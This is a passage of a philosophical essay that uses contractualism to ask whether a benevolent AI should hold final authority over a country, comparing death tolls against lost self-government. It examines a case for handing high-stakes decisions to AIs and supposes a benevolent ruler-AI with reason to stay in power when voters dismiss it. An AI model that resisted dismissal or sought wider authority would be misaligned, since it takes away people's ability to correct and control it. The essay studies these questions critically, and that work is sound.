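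If the danger is spread evenly, Ana and Tomas face the same choice before anyone knows who will die. Under self-government, each has a share in control, now or later, and an extra 3 in 1,000 risk of dying each year. That risk is high compared with dangers that people knowingly accept. The American figures in the table are approximate, and the last column shows how many people would die each year if everyone in a country of ten million faced the same risk.

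| Source of risk | Yearly risk of death | Deaths a year among ten million |
|---|---|---|
| American roads | 1 in 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Logging, one of the deadliest American jobs | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Self-government in the lives version | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |

Loggers choose their job, get paid for it, and can leave. Keeping self-government would expose everyone, including children, to three times the risk loggers face.

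The risk can also be roughly measured in money. American regulators value a reduction in risk that saves one life on average at more than $10 million, based largely on how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. At $10 million a life, a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 is equivalent to each citizen losing $30,000 a year, three times the $10,000 that AI rule would give an average citizen in the prosperity version. The $30,000 figure may be too low, since people who accept a little extra money for a tiny risk might want proportionally much more for a large one.

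The ex ante view therefore solves the problem of the single child without making 30,000 deaths a year easy to accept. An AI that saved one person a year would reduce each citizen's annual risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Nobody has much reason to give up political control for that, even though somebody will certainly die without the AI.

Some philosophers think it should matter that someone is certain to be harmed, even if each person's risk is small. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will give Z pneumonia. If Z doesn't disarm it, the mine will seriously injure one of the workers, which is ten times worse than pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of injury, so if complaints are judged ex ante, by each person's expected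 harm, Z has the strongest complaint and may leave the mine alone. This seems wrong, because one of the workers is certain to suffer a much greater harm than Z would.

But Z avoids pneumonia at the expense of other people. In the invented country, every citizen would bear the risk under self-government and lose control under the AI, so nobody is in Z's position as long as the risk is equal. Citizens who refuse an AI that would save one life a year are more like a hundred workers who agree that none of them should get pneumonia to remove a tiny danger they all share.

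James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they admit ex post complaints, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everybody's gains and losses. If everyone faced equal risks, the two methods would indeed tend to agree about AI rule. This isn't much of an objection to the ex ante view here, provided that analysts count control as something people lose. Nobody would have to bear a burden for somebody else's benefit, so contractualists would not need to protect anyone from having their losses outweighed by other people's gains.

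### Burdens over a whole life

People may underestimate the harm self-government allows if they compare a lifetime's loss of control with one year's risk. Suppose the risk of a preventable death is the same at every age, and everyone who escapes it lives to eighty. A newborn then has about a 27% chance of a preventable death before eighty under self-government, and about 8% under the AI. That difference, roughly one chance in five, shortens lives by a little over eight years on average, nearly as much as lifelong smoking does.

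The loss of control also grows over a lifetime. Scanlon holds that whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on what it would be like to comply with it generally, not just once. A passerby can't reasonably reject a principle requiring him to ruin his clothes to save a drowning child, partly because such emergencies are rare, so he would give up little more over his whole life than he does that day. But people could reasonably reject a principle that made them weigh everyone's interests equally in every decision, because they could never favor their friends or carry out a plan.

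If the AI overrode only one vote in a generation, perhaps to stop an epidemic, its defenders could compare the override to rescuing someone drowning in a pond. But AI rule would take away people's final say on every public matter for the rest of their lives. Even so, it wouldn't paralyze their lives in the way Scanlon describes, since they could still favor their friends and make their own plans.

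Murphy denies that the effects of general compliance should matter in justifying one person's treatment of another. Lawmakers can consider such effects because they have courts and police to make people comply, but he thinks moral theorists have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance. His objection has less force here than it would against a principle about promises, because AI rule is a legal arrangement and the AI's decisions would bind everybody in the country whether or not they accepted the principle behind them.

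Even if most citizens would be sensible to trade control for eight more years of life, Tomas can object to their making that trade for him, just as he could object if they forced him into an organ-sharing scheme. But he can't keep control while they give theirs up, so if his objection prevails, they must also run the risk of the harm that AI rule would prevent.

### People who know that they are in danger

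The ex ante argument depends on danger being spread evenly, and it rarely is. Suppose that 400 people in the invented country have a rare kidney disease, and that voters have refused to pay for the only drug that works. These patients know that they will die if the vote stands, so they can't treat their deaths as a risk of 3 in 1,000, and their ex ante complaint is about as strong as Ana's was ex post.

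The patients, however, need the AI to overturn only one decision. A principle that let it overturn votes condemning identifiable people to death would save the patients. It would also take much less from Tomas than full AI rule would, so he would have a hard time rejecting it.

Many people make a similar distinction between two ambulance policies described by the philosopher Frances Kamm. The first lets ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The second forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see when the delay would kill the five patients on board. The numbers are the same, but these people would permit only the first policy. A constitution that lets voters make mistakes resembles letting ambulances speed, while letting the 400 patients die resembles refusing to brake.

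Some people are not among the 400 patients but still run more risk than the average citizen. If the poorest tenth of the country had an additional yearly risk of 12 in 1,000, contractualists would have to consider that group's prospects separately and could not answer its objection by citing a low national average.

Some people may run the same risk as everyone else but get less in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and is killed by falling airplane debris. He had an ex ante complaint, since air travel endangered him without benefiting him. Vera, who finds politics tedious, could similarly complain that she has to risk her life for self-government she doesn't want. The encyclopedia suggests that Jeb does benefit from a broader principle that lets people live in their own ways, even if some of those ways slightly endanger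 others. Opponents of AI rule could likewise tell Vera that she benefits from living among people who may govern themselves. That might satisfy her if the risk were slight, but it is unlikely to if she has a one in five chance of dying early.

Frick's own example shows that the ex ante view may leave out how many people will die. A fixed sum can pay either to rescue a few trapped miners or to make the mine safer and so save more miners later. If the safety measures would reduce each miner's risk only from 3% to 1%, and there aren't very many miners, Scanlon thinks the trapped ones have the stronger complaint. But with enough miners, rescuing one person now could mean twenty deaths later, even though each miner's risk is the same as before. Frick finds this hard to accept, and concludes that if it is wrong to allow those deaths, the explanation may have to include the impersonal value of the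 lives. Scanlon suggests that so many deaths might instead make it unreasonable for the trapped miner to insist on rescue, but says this isn't obvious to him.

If Frick is right, showing that people could reasonably reject AI rule would not settle whether they should reject it. Keeping the AI out might wrong nobody but still be wrong because it shows too little regard for 30,000 lives a year.

### A case for handing the largest decisions to AI

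The invented AI saves thousands of people in one country, but some advocates of AI decision-making are thinking of far more lives. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, expects AIs to become more virtuous than people because their makers can design them to be good, whereas evolution was not guided by morality. He also expects them to be more intelligent and to decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

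He favors AIs that reflect on moral questions and revise their values, because he thinks every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too. Before such a handoff, he wants people to establish that the AIs meet six conditions:

- They have no hidden aims, as shown by their behavior when they could get away with misbehaving or by research into their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy and will change their minds when they meet better arguments.
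- They don't want to fix their present values permanently.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions people give them, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
- They have already made lower-stakes decisions well, such as those involved in running a company.

The AI in the test case is benevolent and reliable by stipulation, so it has already passed the conditions that matter most here.

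Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the worry that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise humans. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than giving it up. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, and points out that few people object to denying children the vote. Finally, he argues that the stakes outweigh the loss of human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and Bentham's Bulldog concludes from this that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

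Contractualists can't accept that last step as it stands, because it depends on adding up different people's losses. But they can agree with his example, that it would have been worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a world war that wiped out a continent, without adding up losses, because each of the war's victims would have lost far more than that one person. The table separates the premises in the same way.

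| Premise | What supports it | What contractualists can use |
|---|---|---|
| AIs would make better and faster decisions | A comparison of decision-makers | Complaints of individuals whom worse decisions would harm |
| Human control would forfeit nearly all the value the future could hold | Impersonal value | Nothing, unless it would leave particular individuals worse off |
| A handoff would benefit billions of minds for each human who lost a say | A sum | The complaint of each mind, taken singly |
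| Humans would mistreat many digital minds | Harm to individuals | The complaint of each mind that would suffer |
| Digital minds would have no vote | Harm to individuals | Each mind's complaint about having no share in control |

His argument depends mainly on the premise about value. He guesses that a future built on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steered toward any moral aim would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The best future might contain enormous numbers of happy digital minds. But if humans stay in charge and never create those minds, no one exists to complain of missing out on a happy life.

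The complaints of digital minds that do exist, now or in the future, are much harder to dismiss. Suppose that humans ran millions of conscious programs in misery because it was cheap. If AI control were the only way to prevent this, each program could reject a principle that let humans keep control. Its complaint would be stronger than Tomas's for the same reason that Ana's is. The program could have this complaint even if it doesn't exist yet, because Scanlon counts future people, and a conscious program with a point of view could have a complaint on the same grounds.

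Yet the choice between human and AI control may also determine which minds exist. If a program whose life was mediocre but worth living would never have existed under AI control, it could not claim that AI control would have been better for it. Only minds whose lives were worse than not existing could clearly complain of having been created. Minds that would exist either way could complain of anything that human control made worse for them.

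The complaint about votes supports giving digital minds the vote rather than accepting AI rule. If digital minds are persons, a country that denies them votes takes from them what an AI ruler would take from Tomas. Bentham's Bulldog considers political rights for digital minds one of the most promising routes to a handoff. Humans would then be a small minority and might lose nearly every vote, as Northern Ireland's Catholics once did. But if humans kept the solar system, as he also proposes, they could go on governing themselves on Earth. In these forms, neither proposal would require anyone to accept an AI that overruled a majority of them.

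### Parfit's objections

Parfit's main argument for admitting impersonal reasons concerns future people. Suppose a community chooses an energy policy that is slightly better for people alive now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century from now. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive then would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy harmed them. Parfit still thought the policy may be wrong, and that people alive today could reject a principle permitting it because the policy would make things go much worse.

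To show that numbers matter, Parfit imagined doctors who must choose whom to treat. In one case, Jack will die at 30 without treatment and the other patients will die at 70. The doctors can give Jack forty more years or give each of the others five. Parfit thought it fairly plausible that they should treat Jack even if there were twenty or more other patients, but too extreme to say so however many there were. In another case, everybody, including Jack, will die at 30. The doctors can let Jack live to 70, or let Jack and a million others live to 35. If we compare complaints one pair at a time, the doctors should give Jack the forty years, a conclusion Parfit called clearly false.

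He concluded that Scanlon had misdiagnosed what is wrong with utilitarianism. In his view, utilitarians are right to count how many people are affected but wrong to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed. He wanted contractualists to add up people's complaints but give more weight to those of the worse off.

If Parfit is right that complaints can be added together, the death of one child would no longer be enough to end self-government. Ana would be much worse off than any of the ten million citizens who would lose control to save her, but their combined claims would outweigh hers. However, the sum also includes everyone else the AI would save. If it prevents 30,000 deaths a year, 333 citizens lose a year of control for each life saved, which is equivalent to about four people living to eighty without ever having political control. If four people could save a nine-year-old by giving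 up political control for life, their refusal would be hard to defend, particularly since she would be the worst off. Adding up complaints therefore leads to much the same verdict in the lives version as comparing risks ex ante.

Admitting impersonal reasons would change more, because Bentham's Bulldog could then appeal to the value of the happy minds that humans would fail to create. If that value counted in proportion to the number of minds, no loss of human control could outweigh it. Parfit's view doesn't commit him to this, since he gave extra weight to the badly off, and minds that never exist aren't badly off. Opponents of AI rule could also appeal to the value of a world in which peoples govern themselves, an appeal that Scanlon's theory doesn't allow.

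Scanlon's theory covers only one part of morality, so he can agree that losing a wonderful future full of digital minds might be a reason to let AIs decide. But on his view, people who refused would not wrong those minds.

### Where rejection stops being reasonable

Suppose for now that AI rule is the only way to prevent the deaths, and that everyone runs the same risk. If the AI would save about 1,200 people a year, self-government would be as dangerous as American roads. People accept that danger for the convenience of driving, and a share in governing their country seems worth at least as much, so they could reasonably reject AI rule. If the AI would save 30,000 people a year, self-government would shorten the average life by about eight years. Rejecting AI rule no longer seems reasonable then, because few people have reason to value political control that highly, and those who do would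 be imposing the same loss on Ana.

At 10,000 deaths a year, the loggers' level of risk, self-government shortens lives by about three years on average. Someone could defend accepting this loss if they thought joint authorship of the laws was among the best things in life, but not if they thought it was a modest good. The threshold for reasonable rejection probably lies near this level of risk, but Scanlon's theory doesn't fix the normalized value of a share in self-government exactly enough to determine whether people could reasonably reject AI rule at 8,000 deaths a year but not at 12,000.

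The line would be lower if the deaths fell mainly on one district or on people who already knew that they would die, although their complaints might justify overriding only a few decisions. It would be higher if people could prevent most of the deaths without giving up control, because only the remaining deaths would count against self-government. If people listened to the AI's advice but made the final decisions themselves, 6,000 deaths a year would remain.

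## AI advice, revocable AI rule and AI rule adopted by vote

In the lives version, Ana dies because voters reject new water pipes, and an AI with the final say would save her. An AI might also save her by explaining to the voters what is in the water. Contractualists compare a principle with its alternatives, so AI rule becomes easier to reject if another arrangement saves nearly as many people and takes less away from everyone. Scanlon made this sort of comparison when he objected to institutions that deny people choices they could easily provide, as in his example of overtime work.

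### The deaths that advice would not prevent

In the advice version, people take enough of the AI's advice to save 24,000 of the 30,000 people whom AI rule would save each year. Someone who objects to AI rule therefore has to defend only the people's right to make the final decision, which results in 6,000 more deaths a year than AI rule would.

The table shows what this means for one citizen if everyone faces the same risk. The last column assumes, as before, that the risk is the same at every age and that people who avoid a preventable death live to eighty.

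| What people keep | Extra deaths a year, compared with AI rule | Extra yearly risk | Average loss of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government without the AI | 30,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 8.4 years |
| The last word, after hearing the AI | 6,000 | 0.6 in 1,000 | 1.8 years |

A yearly risk of death of 0.6 in 1,000 is about five times the risk of dying on American roads and a little over half the risk loggers face. At $10 million a life, it is equivalent to each citizen losing $6,000 a year. That is less than the $10,000 an average citizen would forgo in the prosperity version, so anyone who thinks people could reasonably keep control in that version should probably think so here too. The death toll is also below 10,000 a year, the level near which rejecting AI rule seemed to stop being reasonable. But it isn't far below, and a citizen would not be foolish to prefer almost two more years of life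 to a vote.

This result depends on how much of the advice people take. If they adopted only enough to save 20,000 people, keeping the last word would result in 10,000 more deaths a year, and it is doubtful that they could reasonably insist on keeping it. The result also depends on measuring complaints by people's prospects beforehand. If Ana turns out to be among the 6,000, her complaint afterwards is as strong as it ever was.

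The remaining deaths probably wouldn't be evenly spread either. Voters have more reason to follow advice that protects them than advice that costs them money and protects somebody else. They might quickly agree to clean up a city's water but refuse to pay for ventilating the mines in a poor district. If half of the 6,000 deaths were among the poorest tenth of the country, each of those million people would have an extra yearly risk of death of 3 in 1,000 under the advice version, compared with AI rule. The average citizen has the same extra risk under unaided self-government.

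In that case, the poorest could reasonably insist on more than advice. But like the 400 kidney patients, they would need the AI or a court only to overturn votes that put them in much greater danger than everyone else.

### Advice that people always take

A husband who asks his wife's sister what present to buy his wife still makes the choice himself, because he is free to ignore her advice. But suppose a parliament has accepted five hundred of an AI's recommendations in a row. Whenever members objected, the AI explained why they were mistaken, and they came to agree. They may have been right to agree every time, but it would be hard to say what the parliament was contributing.

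People who plan for powerful AI now distinguish between handing over decisions and handing over trust. People hand over decisions when an AI makes them, or when a human official approves whatever the AI suggests. They hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them great harm if it chose to. They can do one without the other. An AI that draws up school timetables makes decisions but couldn't do much damage. A government that only takes advice from an AI still trusts it a great deal if the AI also maintains the software in every power station.

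By this standard, a people that always takes an AI's advice has handed over its decisions, whatever powers its constitution gives it. Rost raises a similar worry about the Wisconsin ruling that let a program's predictions inform criminal sentences but not determine them. He thinks judges can keep to that distinction because they can still judge for themselves, and he questions whether people could do so with an AI that greatly outperformed them.

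In the invented country, the people reject enough of the AI's advice to cause 6,000 deaths a year, which is evidence that they still decide. If they took all of it, no one would die because they had the last word, but they might not be exercising much judgment. It would matter which advice they accepted without argument. If they deferred to the AI about sewage but argued with it about schools and punishment, they would keep most of what makes collective control worth having.

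How the AI persuaded voters would also matter. If it used whatever arguments worked, good or bad, it could win their agreement without the result expressing their own judgment. To guard against this, a country could require the AI to publish the best case against each of its recommendations, or take advice from several AIs with different makers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends treating an AI's account of what the public thinks as a tool for self-discovery, and argues that making such an account binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

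### A right to dismiss the AI

Under revocable AI rule, the AI overrides votes on ordinary matters, but the people can vote to remove it every ten years, say. The AI could be an elected president, which Forethought lists among the ways a handover might happen. Voters already live with something similar, since elected parliaments often pass laws that most people oppose, and voters have to wait for the next election to respond. Tomas would still have a share in one important decision, and he would have less reason to complain that he was in the AI's power.

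Voters could keep the right to dismiss the AI without many more people dying. Suppose they dismiss it for one term in ten and govern with its advice in the meantime. An extra 6,000 people then die in each year of that term, an average of 600 a year over all ten terms. That is half the number who would die each year if the country's road death rate matched America's. Defenders of permanent AI rule would have to show that avoiding this risk matters more to someone than being able to remove their ruler matters to everyone else. It is much easier to show that 30,000 deaths a year are too many. So even if the lives version justifies AI rule, it doesn't justify making that rule permanent.

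Some arguments favor making AI rule permanent. In an interview with Fin Moorhouse published by Forethought, Matthew Adelstein discussed whether humans should be able to take back control from AIs or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Voters might dismiss a good AI in a panic or because a demagogue turned them against it. Two hostile countries might also agree to disarm only if neither could remove the AI that enforced their treaty.

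But Odysseus himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, and the order bound him for a short time against a danger he could name. A vote for permanent AI rule would mostly bind people other than those who voted for it. To avoid ending AI rule in a panic, a people could require two votes a year apart. It could also give an AI permanent power over one treaty without giving it the final word on everything else.

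It is harder to say whether a benevolent AI would leave when dismissed. It aims at the people's good and knows that its dismissal will lead to 6,000 more deaths a year, so its benevolence seems to give it a reason to stay. A revocable ruler must therefore also be willing to accept a dismissal that it considers a mistake. AI researchers call this willingness to accept correction or shutdown corrigibility. Rost suggests that an AI might value being open to correction, or that its builders might make it unable to resist, but he says nobody has shown how to guarantee either in an AI capable enough to govern. He leaves open that such an AI might choose to accept correction because people's trust helped it govern well.

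If the AI could stay when dismissed but chooses to leave, republicans will say that the people are still in its power, like the slave of a kind master. That seems right, although the complaint is weaker if the AI has already agreed to leave on request. The test case could stipulate that the AI is corrigible, just as it stipulates that the AI is benevolent. In a real country, people would need good evidence that the AI would leave before they could place much value on their right to dismiss it.

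### Losing the skill or the will to take over

After forty years of AI rule, hardly anybody of working age would have made a final decision on a major public matter. Dismissing the AI might then cause far more than 6,000 deaths a year, because people would govern worse than they did before AI rule. Voters who knew this would have to keep the AI, even if they badly wanted to govern themselves. As Rost says, the formal power to override such an AI isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

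One suggestion made in 2026 was that AIs might hand decisions back after a dangerous period had passed, so people should not dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. A critic answered that institutions can formally survive after the people in them have lost the ability to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals get no practice at devising plans or making decisions under pressure, and people who have never done a job find it hard to review that work well. People are also less likely to notice the decline the better the AI performs.

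This criticism seems correct, but a country could partly prevent the loss it describes. Airline pilots practice flying by hand in simulators because they rarely need to do it on an ordinary flight. Similarly, a tenth of a country's districts could govern themselves each year with only the AI's advice. At the advice version's rate of extra deaths, this would cause about 600 extra deaths a year, and rotating the districts would share the risk fairly. However, running a district would not teach anyone to run a foreign policy or a central bank.

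The right to dismiss the AI would still have value for people who kept the skill to govern but had no wish to use it, because people can have reason to value a choice they never make. A woman who has never wanted to leave her home town is still better off than one whose government forbids her to leave. The right would lose its value if the AI had shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that they could no longer imagine dismissing it.

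The power to revoke an AI's rule might also become pointless if people thought themselves unfit to use it. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, a ruler is legitimate only if people authorize it conditionally, as members of a community of relative equals. The paper asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that people consider superintelligent, and concludes that their authorization would become unconditional, their deference would become blind, and they would lose part of the basis of their self-respect. This conclusion is a little too strong. A patient can change surgeons without knowing more about surgery than the one she leaves, and people can dismiss an AI because they would rather decide for themselves. But they have to consider this a respectable reason, and they may not after two generations of deferring to an AI.

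Rost also expects a limited AI's powers to grow. A legislature that sees it do well on one subject has good reason to give it another. Each grant of power is democratic, but together they leave the legislature with little to do. An emergency may lead the AI to go beyond its mandate, and if it succeeds, people will probably approve afterward. He compares this with ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The system worked while the dictator belonged to a community that expected him to step down and could make him regret it if he didn't.

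The Roman time limit suggests that an AI's powers should expire unless people renew them. If people lost interest, power would then return to them automatically, whereas an AI that stayed until a majority voted to remove it would remain in office.

### Putting an AI in power by vote

The principle under test does not cover an AI that a people has voted into power. Slater imagines a case in which politicians begin to use policies designed by an AI called Landru, named after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*, because they are much better than the politicians' own policies. Eventually a politician goes against Landru's guidance, with bad results. The outraged citizens hold a referendum and decide to defer to Landru automatically from then on.

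Slater thinks the citizens would still be missing something. He compares them to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without being asked. The employer can feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same furniture. If he had told the assistant to make such decisions, the assistant wouldn't wrong him, but he might still feel that he had too little part in them. By this reasoning, Landru wouldn't wrong the people who voted for it, though they would have chosen to give up something valuable.

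Slater doesn't think one referendum is enough for a people to remain autonomous. He thinks a person or group is autonomous over a long period, by making enough sufficiently important decisions. He considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, which would give somebody who voted from the age of eighteen to eighty only one or two votes. He doesn't say exactly how often people must vote, but he says they need more than an occasional say. A vote every few years would be much closer to an ordinary election.

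He also argues that people can't authorize what they don't understand:

1. A people is autonomous only if it is responsible for the decisions that shape its common life.
2. To be responsible for a decision, it must be liable for the consequences, which requires knowing something about what was decided and why.
3. If an AI can't explain its decisions, the people can't know why it made them.
4. A people therefore can't authorize the decisions of an AI that can't explain itself.

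Slater doesn't require every citizen to follow the explanation, since those who understand it can explain it to the others. He also allows that the public may sometimes need only to indicate a general direction. This concession makes his argument less demanding than it first seems. Voters could authorize an AI to reduce preventable deaths without understanding each decision, much as they authorize a central bank to keep prices stable. It is harder to see how they could authorize an AI to choose a country's aims for reasons that none of them could follow.

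Contractualists have their own reason to require that voters understand what they are agreeing to. Scanlon says in his lectures that people's agreement to an outcome usually helps make it legitimate, but not under conditions such as brainwashing or mental incapacity. A referendum on AI rule would be most doubtful if voters had come to rely on the AI for their information. Slater suggests in passing that Landru itself might propose getting rid of the politicians. Even if the AI's advice were honest, voters could not independently check the case for giving it power. A careful country would keep the AI out of the campaign and vote twice, some years apart.

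### People who voted no, and people who never voted

Suppose 3.6 million people vote to install the AI permanently and 2.4 million, including Tomas, vote against it. Although the majority authorized the AI, Tomas did not. Outvoted citizens normally have to accept the result, partly because they will have an equal share in the next decision and may win it. Permanent AI rule takes that share away, so Tomas does not have this reason to accept the result.

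The referendum still removes part of Tomas's complaint. No outsider imposed the AI, the country followed its accepted way of making decisions, and he had as much say as anyone. But he still loses his share in every later decision. In the prosperity version, he could reasonably reject a principle that lets a majority take that share from him permanently, because the majority could have had nearly all the extra income from an AI that voters could later dismiss. A larger majority wouldn't make much difference, since his loss doesn't depend on how many people voted against him. His complaint would be much weaker if the majority chose a revocable AI.

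People born later have even less reason to feel bound by the vote. If adults' ages are evenly spread between eighteen and eighty, then forty years after the referendum almost two-thirds of adults will have been too young to vote in it or not yet born. Every constitution binds people who had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson thought this unjust and suggested in 1789 that constitutions should expire after nineteen years. But most constitutions, unlike permanent AI rule, allow later generations to amend them.

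People born under AI rule can object to those who maintain the AI, for as long as anyone could still restore the vote and refuses to. Defenders might reply that AI rule changed who was born, so these people, like those born under Parfit's energy policy, can't say that it harmed them. But their objection doesn't depend on that claim.

In a referendum on AI rule, people choose whether to have further choices. As Scanlon noted, people differ over how much they value that choice too. Vera would be glad never to consider the question again, while Tomas wants to keep considering it. A vote can't satisfy both, but a revocable arrangement would burden Vera much less than a permanent one would burden Tomas. She would have to think about the AI only once every ten years, or she could ignore the vote, as she does most others.

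### Consent from the rest of the world

A country's vote can't authorize risks to its neighbors. Rost cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for the argument that nobody may develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) without humanity's explicit consent. The argument is about building such an AI, not about voting to let it rule, but a country that wanted a superintelligent ruler would first need somebody to build one.

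In the test case, foreigners have little to complain about, because everyone knows that the AI is benevolent and that it governs only one country. In reality, nobody could be sure that the AI was benevolent or that its rule would stop at the border, and a mistake might kill people abroad who had no say in the referendum. Foreigners would then have a strong complaint against that country's voters, much as people living below a dam would if a town upstream had voted to build it cheaply.

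It is less clear what would count as humanity's consent. If everybody had to agree, any one person could stop the AI from being built, however many people it would save. If a majority of the world's population were enough, some countries would have to accept it against the wishes of nearly all their citizens. Contractualism avoids this difficulty because it requires only that nobody could reasonably reject the risk, not that everyone has agreed to it. Even so, people can't tell whether others have reasonable objections without asking them. Aguirre offers a more practical condition than universal consent in "The choice before us", the final chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He says humanity could decide to go further with AI after "a meaningful global dialogue" and with strong safety guarantees.

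### What younger American voters said

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* gives some idea of how people might vote. According to The Washington Times (2025), the company surveyed 1,496 likely voters in the United States aged 18 to 39 for the Heartland Institute between October 31 and November 2, 2025, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. As Rasmussen Reports describes it, the proposal in the survey would transfer power from most human lawmakers to an advanced AI system, which would control "the majority of public policy decisions".

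Of everyone surveyed, 41% supported the proposal (21% strongly), 49% opposed it (35% strongly), and 10% were unsure. The opponents' lead is too large to be sampling error alone. When Rasmussen Reports asked about letting an AI determine people's rights, including rights of speech, religion and property, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 56%.

These results suggest that Vera's view isn't rare among younger voters. They don't cover voters over 39, so they can't show how a national referendum would turn out. The proposal as described also omits whether the AI would govern better than the lawmakers and whether voters could remove it. Some supporters may have been expressing contempt for Congress, and some opponents may have assumed that the AI would be unreliable.

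Even if a survey described benevolent AI rule perfectly, respondents would have trouble accepting its assumptions. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign that they don't trust AI. If he is right, many of them may not have fully accepted that the AI was more accurate. They may also have wanted both a human and the AI to read the scans, which would be closer to the advice version than to rejecting AI.

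The Rasmussen results bear on the normalized value of political control, though no survey could settle whether people could reasonably reject AI rule. If two-fifths of younger voters would give up much of their control without any promise of better government, anyone who claims that control is worth a great deal to everyone needs to explain why these voters would give it up.

### A ban on delegating

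Opponents of AI rule might want to forbid a people from giving an AI the final word, even if its citizens vote to do so. Vera could object that this ban would deny her both the benefits of AI rule and a choice about how her country is governed. The second objection should trouble anyone who opposes AI rule because they value collective self-determination, since the ban would override a people's decision about its own institutions. The ban would also be paternalistic if its purpose were to protect the people from losing something valuable.

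In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should generally be free to make their own agreements, but he would not enforce an agreement by which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would give up all future use of his liberty by that one act. The same reasoning supports a ban on making an AI's rule permanent, and the case is stronger because Tomas and later generations never agreed to it. The reasoning doesn't support a ban on revocable AI rule, because people could end it, just as they can quit a job.

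So the people who want to delegate could reasonably reject a total ban. They would have much weaker grounds for rejecting a ban on permanent delegation alone, because they could still have an AI govern them for as long as they kept voting for it. Tomas might then complain about living under the AI between votes. His complaint would be real but modest, and in the lives version the people who would die without the AI would have a stronger one.

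A wider ban is easier to defend where nobody can tell whether a delegation will stay revocable. An AI might refuse to leave, or people might lose the ability to govern without it, and they might discover this too late. Until they had better evidence, they could reasonably insist on limiting AI to advice and to small, well-defined powers. Aguirre's proposal is also conditional, since he would leave humanity free to go further later. In the invented country, waiting would mean 6,000 more deaths a year. The people who would die could reasonably object to waiting if everyone already knew that the AI was benevolent and would leave when dismissed. If nobody knew that yet, they couldn't be sure that the AI would save them or that they could ever get rid of it.
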